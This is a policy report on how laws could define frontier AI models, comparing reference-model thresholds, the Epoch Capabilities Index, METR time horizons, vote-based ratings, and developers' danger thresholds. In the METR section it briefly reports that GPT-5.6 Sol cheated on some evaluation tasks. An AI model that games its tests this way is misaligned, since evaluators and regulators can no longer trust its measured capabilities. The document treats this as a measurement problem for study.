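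Removing 20 models at random made even less difference, with an average tau of 0.98. This suggests the failed tests didn't distort the weights much. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the method "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", though they describe these tests as preliminary.

A law would depend only on which side of the line a model is on, not on whether the overall ranking is stable. With random errors of 2.5 points on each test, the combined score has a standard deviation of about 0.13. If GPT-4o's line stays fixed, Mistral Large would cross it about 35% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B, which is above the line at 1.108, would fall below it about 19% of the time. Kendall's tau barely changes when this happens, because each crossing may swap only one pair of neighbours in the ranking.

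Errors of 2.5 points are not large, although Hobbhahn and colleagues describe even their smallest errors as big. Chance alone gives GPQA Diamond a standard error of 3.5 points for a model like Mistral Large, and changes in how a tester runs a benchmark can affect scores much more.

A regulator could avoid some disputes by setting the line in a wide gap between models instead of at one model's exact score. In this table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.779 and the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scores 1.337. That difference is almost nine times the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. New models would soon fill it, but the regulator could then look for another gap.

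### Testing in stages

To keep costs down, most models would take only some of the tests. In the illustrative version, models that score at least 65% on MMLU-Pro go on to take GPQA Diamond and MATH. Only those that score at least 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH take the other tests, including the expensive ones for agents, and get a combined score.

In the table, the first stage eliminates 19 models and the second eliminates three more. Of the 11 that remain, nine are at or above GPT-4o's line, counting GPT-4o itself. The early stages don't eliminate any model that would have reached the line, so in this example they save a great deal of work without changing the result. But this comparison can miss a wrongly eliminated model, because bad testing that makes a model fail the first stage also makes its combined score misleadingly low, as happened with R1.

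The cut-offs are also close to the reference model's scores. GPT-4o's 43.9% on GPQA Diamond is only about one standard error above the 40% cut-off, so on a different set of equally hard questions it could easily have dropped out in the second stage. A model that is poor at science but exceptionally good at programming would drop out before anyone tested its programming, even though the combined score lets a strength make up for a weakness. A regulator who wanted the stages only to save money would have to set the cut-offs much lower.

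### Can the tests stay the same?

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to review the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, and to replace any saturated benchmark. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, each of the three could miss at most one question. If the answer key contained two mistakes, the benchmark could never count as saturated unless the regulator lowered the maximum, which the proposal allows.

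HumanEval shows that a benchmark can lose its value before it meets the proposal's definition of saturation. The top three HumanEval scores in the table are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, which don't meet that definition.

None of the four benchmarks is likely to separate today's leading models reliably. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought in 2025 that MMLU-Pro might be almost saturated. On the hardest level of MATH, o3-mini had already reached 95%. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's research-level problems, so a model like it should easily solve school competition problems. GPQA Diamond had more room left, but it has too few questions to rank models that score near the top. At a score of 90%, its standard error is about two points.

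The agent tests have not lasted well either. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty tests, four months after the Joint Research Centre published the proposal. Using only 50 of its problems also makes the result imprecise, with a standard error of about seven percentage points if a model solves half of them.

The requirement that benchmarks be well known makes this worse. By the time a benchmark has 100 citations, developers have had time to train for it, and its questions have probably spread online. The regulator could keep some questions secret, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, but then developers couldn't check their own models before notifying the regulator.

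To replace a benchmark, the regulator would have to calculate a new formula and test the reference model again, which is possible only if the model still exists. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-4 in March 2026, so a law that named it would now depend on OpenAI's help. A model whose parameters are public, such as Llama 3.1 405B, would be a safer choice because the regulator could keep a copy.

A regulator could also keep the old tests. Saturation matters much less if the threshold stays at GPT-4o's level, because the tests then only have to distinguish models like GPT-4o from weaker ones. The main danger would be contamination, which could lift weak models' scores above the threshold. If the threshold instead rose with the best models, the regulator would need new, harder tests whenever the old ones stopped separating those models.

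### A fixed line or a moving one?

With a fixed reference model, a developer knows which model its own will be compared with, and a model above the line today will still be above it in five years. But other developers catch up quickly. In February 2025, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, eight other models in the table were already above its line. A fixed line would eventually cover nearly every new model, including cheap ones from small companies.

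The AI Act's definition instead changes as models improve, because Article 3(64) compares a model's capabilities with those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Read strictly, this would cover only o3-mini in the February 2025 table, since no other model matches its combined score. Hobbhahn and colleagues read it more broadly and would put the line between the weakest model that counts as "most advanced" and the strongest one that doesn't. The regulator therefore has to decide which models are the most advanced before it can set the line. The formula then applies that decision consistently to other models.

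The choice of reference model has a large effect. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Neither is in the table, but o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, is. Using it as the reference would put two of the 33 models at or above the line, instead of nine.

Lawyers also disagree about whether matching the best models is enough to bring a model under the Act's extra duties. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it, because otherwise the duties would apply to an advanced model with nearly perfect safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, safeguards don't help a developer escape the classification. If the paper is right, even a perfect test of capability would not be enough to classify a model, because its risk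 would also have to be assessed.

Another approach is to define the frontier by time. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by its member companies, does this for membership purposes in *Our mission*. The forum counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if the model outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison uses a range of ordinary benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar definition for deciding which companies need independent audits. It includes models and complete systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks.

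Both definitions stay current without anyone naming a new reference model, but they still need an agreed set of tests and a way to combine the scores.

The Joint Research Centre's table can show how such a line would move if the models in it were the only ones in existence and the forum's definition used the combined score. In April 2025, the best model more than a year old would have been Claude 3 Opus, with 0.493, so Llama 3.1 405B, with 0.523, would have counted as a frontier model. GPT-4o turned a year old in May, which would have raised the line to 0.993 and excluded Llama. In September, o1-preview would have raised it to 2.792 and excluded DeepSeek-V3, which was then about nine months old.

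Neither Llama nor V3 would have become less dangerous. If V3 could help someone write malicious software in August, it could still do so in October, and anyone could download it. A moving threshold is therefore a poor way to ensure that developers keep taking precautions against a particular danger.

There are good reasons to accept this for some duties. Brundage and colleagues point out that the risks of the most capable systems are the least understood because those systems are new. Regulators also have limited staff. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. They warned that the fixed compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider criteria based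 on capability.

A line based on time also has a weakness, because the number of models it covers depends on how fast the field is moving. Brundage and colleagues note that very few systems would qualify if progress slowed, and many more if it sped up. If progress stopped for more than a year, the forum's definition would cover no new models, because none could outperform the year-old leaders. The auditing definition would still cover every model that had caught up with the leaders, since each would be "no more than a year behind".

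Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that any single threshold is imperfect and say that lawmakers should be able to change it. They concede that proxies such as compute and revenue are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why laws use them. A law could combine a fixed threshold for basic precautions that should never lapse with a moving one for expensive duties such as independent audits.

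Neither threshold would reliably catch a model that is dangerous in one field but mediocre in general. Vanschoren, who also worked on the reference-model proposal, warns that such a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack. ESM3, which designs proteins, is a more extreme case, because a test of general knowledge and programming would measure almost none of what it can do.

### A reference model the EU already uses

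The EU's code already uses reference models, but to reduce a company's duties rather than trigger them. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on benchmarks of both general capability and a specific danger. A lower score on one test doesn't offset a higher score on another, although the company may ignore small increases that don't materially raise the risk. If the new model qualifies, the company doesn't need outside experts to evaluate it for that danger.

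This avoids some of the problems with a combined score. The company doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each test, and it has to leave a wide safety margin for measurement errors, so a result like Mistral Large's wouldn't depend on four questions. The code also requires thorough elicitation, which should prevent failures like R1's. Besides comparing benchmark scores, the company must have no reason to expect the new model to cause a materially different kind of harm, and must know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous.

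The reference model is fixed, but it can lose its status if someone later finds its risks unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another one or carry out the assessments it skipped.

A model that was on the EU market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference if there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI could therefore use GPT-4, but a rival probably couldn't, because a company must know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well, and OpenAI has never published most of those details.

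## Which other measures of general capability have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed several measures that could place GPT-4 and much later models on one scale without anyone rerunning the original GPT-4.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's benchmark results into one number. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks, but most models have been tested on only a few of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method. It used 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Averaging the available scores would be misleading, because a model tested only on hard benchmarks would look worse than an equally capable one tested only on easy benchmarks.

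The index instead puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. The idea comes from educational testing, where item response theory makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

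A small example shows how this links models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy test and a new model scored 50% on a hard one. A third model took both tests, and scored 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. If s is a score, the formula rearranges to:

C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

The third model is therefore ln(4)/0.1, or about 13.9 points, above the easy test and the same distance below the hard one, so the hard test is 27.7 points harder. Since the old model is level with the easy test and the new model with the hard one, the new model is 27.7 points ahead of the old one. The formula predicts that the new model would score about 94% on the easy test and the old model about 6% on the hard one.

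The full calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more capability points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has the shallower slope. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities near 145.4, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

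GPT-4 scored 125.8 in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI has also published a score of 167 for Astra. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

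These numbers mean nothing on their own, because Epoch AI chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the formula can convert them into expected benchmark results. A model with GPT-4's score would be expected to get about 2% on ARC-AGI and 17% on WeirdML, and a model with Astra's 166 about 99% and 84%. These are predictions from the fitted curves, and a model's actual results can differ.

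### What can move an index score

Epoch AI fits the index to all the data at once, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. In the example above, suppose someone reruns the third model with a better harness and it scores 25% on the hard test instead of 20%. The gap between the old and new models falls from 27.7 points to 24.8, although their own results haven't changed. That change is bigger than Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1. The real index has many more links between tests, so a single result usually matters much less.

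Epoch AI can also change the method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a switch to a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values for each AI model and allows direct comparisons between two models. Such ranges can be wide. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

A law that set its threshold at 125.8 would therefore depend on one edition of the index. It would be safer to require a high probability that a model is above GPT-4 in the same edition. The answer would be clear for any leading model of 2026, but could still be disputed for a small model close to GPT-4's level. Small models are also less likely to have a score. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones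 is "spottier". Epoch AI now includes a model only if it has at least four results between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each test's scale.

The single number also hides differences between models in specific skills. Lee reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A legal threshold of 165 on the general index would cover Astra but exempt Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 scores higher on Epoch AI's software engineering index.

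Ho and colleagues found the same kind of specialisation in older models. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The predictions were still good overall, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score even if it is very capable in its field, so the index could easily underrate a protein-designing model like ESM3.

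The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. The method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of very new benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them at first.

Faults in the tests also affect the index. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Some of the scores in the index come from developers' own reports. Epoch AI adds its own results and those of independent leaderboards, whether or not they favour the developer.

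### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, though the model may finish much sooner.

To calculate the horizon, METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

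Suppose, for simplicity, that the odds of success halve every time a task becomes twice as long. If h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is:

h / (h + t)

METR puts GPT-4's 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes. With this simplified curve, GPT-4 would complete about 33% of seven-minute tasks and 9% of 35-minute tasks. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks shorter than about 53 seconds. The real curve can be steeper or shallower, but a regulator concerned with reliable performance would need to look at more than the 50% point.

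The unit is much easier to understand than an index point. The scale has no upper limit in principle, but METR needs long enough tasks to measure the best models. In May 2026 it described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, because too few are long enough to show where those models begin to fail.

On the simplified curve, a model that completes 80% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 64 hours, and a model that completes 90% has a horizon of 144 hours. With only ten such tasks, going from eight successes to nine would more than double the horizon.

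METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours), depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The horizon is longer when those attempts count as successes rather than failures. On the simplified curve, the three horizons would correspond to success rates of 41%, 82% and 94% on 16-hour tasks. The highest horizon is almost four times the middle one, but their success rates differ by only 12 percentage points.

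Neither way of scoring is obviously right. A model that passes by cheating hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded legitimately if it had been unable to cheat. METR did not consider its estimates for Sol robust. Even the lowest is about 190 times GPT-4's horizon, so Sol is better than GPT-4 at these tasks on any of the estimates, but the uncertainty could affect whether Sol met a legal threshold of 40 hours.

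Epoch AI's index is a rough check on METR's horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons. Their formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 3.8 minutes, close to METR's 3.5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. Sol scores about 36 points higher than GPT-4, which at that rate would mean a horizon of about nine hours. This is only weak evidence for METR's lowest figure over the others, because the relationship may have changed as models improved and Epoch AI revised its method.

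Timing people is also difficult. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes direct timings of human work as "costly, noisy, and difficult to scale across benchmarks". The same task can take an expert who knows the software ten minutes and an equally skilled newcomer two hours. *BRIDGE* therefore estimates the difficulty of tasks from models' successes and failures, with a formula like the one behind the ECI, and uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. This method needs fewer timings, but it works only to the extent that tasks that are hard for models also take people a long time.

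### Ratings from human votes

The usual way to turn votes like those on Chatbot Arena into ratings assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. If A wins 64% of its contests with B, its rating should be about 100 points higher. If B also wins 64% of its contests with C, then A should be about 200 points above C and win 76% of the time, even if visitors have never compared A and C. A computer finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes.

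Like the ECI, this method can link models that have never been compared directly, but the votes don't measure how hard the questions were. Suppose that models A and B are equally good at 90% of the questions visitors ask and split those votes evenly, but A always wins on the other 10%, which are very hard. A then wins 55% of the contests overall, which gives it a lead of about 35 points. A would get the same lead if it were no better at hard questions but had a slightly more pleasant style that won 55% of the votes on every kind of question. A regulator would care much more about an advantage on hard questions than about a more pleasant style.

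A rating also doesn't measure whether either answer was good, because a comparison still produces a winner when both models fail at a difficult task or both succeed. Developers can influence the ratings by testing selectively and adapting their models to voters' tastes.

For the same reason, we can't learn much from a rating about how far a 2026 model is ahead of GPT-4. If a new model were 400 points above GPT-4, voters should prefer GPT-4's answer about 9% of the time, but we still wouldn't know which tasks only the new model can do. The original GPT-4 no longer takes part in new contests, so its position relative to current models depends on old votes and on chains of other models that connect the two periods. Visitors may also now ask different questions and expect better answers. Among recent models, Artificial Analysis' chess-style rating for paid work put Astra about 45 points below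 GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale, judges would therefore prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI leaves ratings of this kind out of its index because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. These ratings have no maximum and depend on which opponents a model has faced.

### Profiles of what tasks demand

A benchmark score combines many abilities. The MMLU question about America's reputation after the financial crisis requires a lot of knowledge and little calculation, whereas a competition mathematics problem may require the opposite. Demand profiles are meant to separate these abilities by rating how much of each a question requires, before considering how well a model answers it.

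*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating how much of each ability a question demands. A language model assigns the ratings by following written instructions. The researchers then look at how the tested model's success rate falls as the demand rises. If it solves 90% of questions that require level 2 of quantitative reasoning, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, its ability is at level 3. Repeating this for every scale produces a profile of the model's abilities.

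The profile can also help predict whether a model will solve a new question, since the question's demands can be compared with the model's abilities. This is more useful than a general average to someone planning a particular application. Because the scales describe the questions, the release of another model doesn't change the levels of existing models.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They published the paper in 2025, so it does not profile any 2026 models. Researchers could still profile the original GPT-4 if they had kept its answers to enough individual questions, because the method can rate questions from existing benchmarks. GPT-4's average scores alone would not be enough.

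Ranking models by their profiles would still require weights whenever neither profile dominates the other.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, do combine the parts into one number. They prepared the framework for the Joint Research Centre to help decide whether a model is general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. They began with 14 cognitive abilities and reduced them to four domains to make testing cheaper:

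- attention and search;
- comprehension and compositional expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The framework measures a model's capability in each domain using the same demand ratings as Zhou and colleagues, compares that capability with human performance, and combines the results into a measure of generality. Burden and colleagues consider several averages. The choice matters most for a model with one serious weakness. If a model reached level 4 in three domains and level 1 in a fourth, its ordinary average would be 3.25. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the four levels and takes the fourth root, would be 2.83. Its harmonic mean, which gives low values even more weight, would be 2.29. If the threshold were 3, the model would count as general-purpose only under the ordinary average.

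Burden and colleagues leave the threshold and the choice of average open, and want both to be revised over time. They designed the approach to remain relevant for about two years. It would need some changes to determine whether a model is better than GPT-4, because a model can be general without being especially capable. A small chatbot that handles all four domains competently might count as general-purpose but be weaker than GPT-4 in each.

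The language model that rates the questions may also misjudge how much reasoning a problem requires, and a model that has memorised an answer looks as if it has all the abilities the question demands. A regulator would therefore still have to check a sample of the ratings and look for contamination.

### Scales based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people rather than with one another. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten areas, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each one 10% of the total score. The areas are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence that Burden and colleagues also draw on.

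GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, but both score zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. An average of ordinary benchmark scores would probably hide this weakness, since most benchmark prompts contain everything the model needs.

The equal weights are easy to understand but hard to justify for a particular law. Hearing counts as much as mathematics, though a regulator concerned about cyberattacks is unlikely to value them equally. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated person. GPT-5 already gets all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that could solve research problems that GPT-5 can't would score no higher in that area. The measure is therefore more useful for finding what models lack than for comparing leading models.

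The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a broader set of capability indicators in 2025. It has nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and handling physical objects. Each scale has five levels, and the top level represents human-level performance. Experts judge which level the best existing AI systems have reached, using benchmark results where suitable ones exist. They placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on each scale.

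These levels describe the state of the technology and weren't designed to score GPT-4 and its competitors separately. Five levels would be too few for that, since two models could be on the same level and still differ greatly in what they can do. A legislator could use the indicators to decide whether a new kind of ability needs regulation, but not which companies the regulation should cover.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* adds human results to Epoch AI's index and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. A single difficulty scale can't represent this properly, so the article tests a version with four separate abilities. That version may describe people and models better, but it no longer gives the single ranking that made the index attractive.

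### How well would these measures work in law?

All of these measures need a model that is at least partly trained. Before training, a developer can try to forecast the result from planned compute. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models. But the gain from ten times more compute varied by generation, from 0.28 to 0.46 units on their original scale. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on that scale is 1.05. A regulator would therefore need results from smaller models made with the same methods, and even then could use them only to decide which models to watch.

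The table compares the measures with the five requirements for a legal definition.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders measure it? | Hard to manipulate? | Stable? | Related to capability or harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No, only a rough forecast | Yes, with enough benchmark results | Partly, because developers can train for the tests | Old scores shift with new data | Good for general capability, poor for specialists |
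| METR's time horizon | No, only a rough forecast | Yes, but timing people is expensive | Depends on the treatment of cheating | Poor above about 16 hours | Good for long software tasks, less clear elsewhere |
| Ratings from votes | No | Yes, if the public can use the model | No, because style and selective testing affect them | Changes with voters and opponents | Measures preference more than capability |
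| Demand profiles | No | Yes, with answers to individual questions | Partly, because contamination raises the levels | Fairly good if the rating instructions stay fixed | Shows particular abilities, but needs weights for a ranking |
| Human-based scales | No | Partly, because some rely on expert judgement | Partly | Fairly good, because the human standard changes slowly | Good for breadth, poor for comparing models above human level |

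## Could rules depend on danger, company size or reach instead of general capability?

Regulators worry about harm, and general capability is only one of its causes. A model that designs proteins can be dangerous even if it is much worse than GPT-4 at most tasks. Access also matters, since a model far better than GPT-4 may do little harm if its developer controls who can use it. A regulator that wants to prevent cyberattacks could test how well models can carry them out and ignore how they compare with GPT-4 overall. A law could also apply to large AI companies, or to models with very many users, without measuring capability.

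### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI developers already use thresholds based on danger. Their safety frameworks describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or restricted access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyberattacks:

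- A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a complete attack on a "reasonably hardened" target.
- A model reaches Critical if it can, with tools but no human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

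Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome. A model crosses it if it helps with major cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues compared the three policies.

This mattered in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classed its model as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy didn't require any response to Mythos Preview's higher score, though the company could still take precautions voluntarily.

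### Who decides that a model is dangerous?

OpenAI wrote the definition of its Critical level and also judges how many systems count as "many", how well defended a "hardened" one is, and how certain it needs to be that a model qualifies. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. Because of that doubt, it paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

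The standard of proof can matter more than the definition. After an inconclusive test, a developer that must add safeguards unless it can rule out a danger will add them, while one that needs proof of danger first will release the model as usual. The more cautious rule makes sense because a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI took the cautious approach to biological risk with GPT-5, which it treated as High although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

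Anthropic's April 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the upper one if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, whose weapons could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached only the lower threshold.

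Anthropic has said that these words are a poor guide. In its April report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that "many models already" give significant help of the more serious kind under a literal reading of the upper threshold. It rejected this "very literal reading" because it didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but an outside inspector who applied the published text would have reached the opposite conclusion about Opus 4.7.

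The tests can also be inconclusive. Anthropic tested how much its models helped people write laboratory protocols, and decided in advance to treat a doubling of people's scores as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so chance alone could explain whether a model's result falls above or below the threshold.

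Developers can also change their frameworks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all weakened or sidestepped their self-written promises within two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so it has an interest in making this case. But Anterola and colleagues describe the same gap in SB 53, which lets California penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a weaker framework than its competitors.

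Common thresholds in law would fix this, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if finding a dangerous property brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The public still relies heavily on developers' investigations. A law can remove much of this incentive by making the tests compulsory, but it then needs another rule for who must run them.

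Tests for known dangers also miss unknown ones. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects danger tests as the main trigger for a pause in AI development. It favors a limit on compute, partly because the limit applies before a dangerous model exists. One co-author, Joep Meindertsma, works for PauseAI.

### From a test score to expected harm

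Anterola and colleagues want to make the developers' thresholds comparable by converting them into expected harm. For one type of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt one type of attack 1,000 times a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 14%, the expected harm rises to $210 million, so the model adds $110 million. The total harm the model is expected to add is the sum of these increases across all types of attack.

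The final step accounts for how the developer releases the model. If restricting access to vetted customers cuts misuse to a twentieth, the $110 million in the example falls to $5.5 million. The same model could therefore be above a legal threshold when anyone can use it and below it when access is restricted. A comparison with GPT-4 would give the same result in both cases, because restricting access doesn't change what the model can do.

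Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public API access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a figure they take from SB 53, the developer would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

They call their numbers illustrative, and several steps are weak:

- They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result rises and falls in proportion, so this uncertainty alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion.
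- They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack so that the parts would add up to the total, and chose the effect of each kind of release themselves. Neither step rests on measurements.
- They use success in the simulated attack as evidence of how often real criminals would succeed, though a simulation can't show this directly.
- They ignore the help that AI gives defenders. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malicious software, where they think AI defences are most advanced.

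Even so, the estimate would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure to be below $1 billion. But SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to damage from a single incident, while most of the estimated harm comes from huge numbers of small crimes. A model could therefore add far more than $1 billion in harm a year without causing any incident of that size. The calculation is better evidence that restricting access matters than that a particular model has met a legal threshold.

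The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose is based on completing the simulated attack, not on the dollar estimate. A model crosses it by completing the attack within 100 million tokens, using a fixed harness. No model had done this before 2026. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with their method, a single success always meets that requirement. For example, one success in ten attempts gives an interval from about 0.25% to 44.5%.

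Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in 100. A regulator could require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 5%, but GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts would then not be enough, because the interval for that result starts at about 2.5%.

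The method produces no number for biological weapons. An attack would have to succeed at several stages in turn, from planning to delivery, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If attackers already have a 50% chance of getting through planning, even perfect help with planning can only double their overall chance. If another stage succeeds only 1% of the time, help with that stage could raise the overall chance up to a hundredfold. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning much more than the practical stages that currently stop most attackers.

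Experts can estimate the missing probabilities, but nobody can check those estimates against real cases, because sophisticated biological attacks have hardly ever happened. For cyberattacks, researchers do have years of records of real break-ins.

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of harm. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is double the normal rate over a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to an extra year of normal progress. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of a fivefold rate for at least three months, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

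On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier rate of about 16, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold. This danger threshold relies on the same kind of general index that a comparison with GPT-4 would use, so new benchmarks or a different harness could change whether a model crosses it.

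### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the law apply to large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount, or count only spending on compute.

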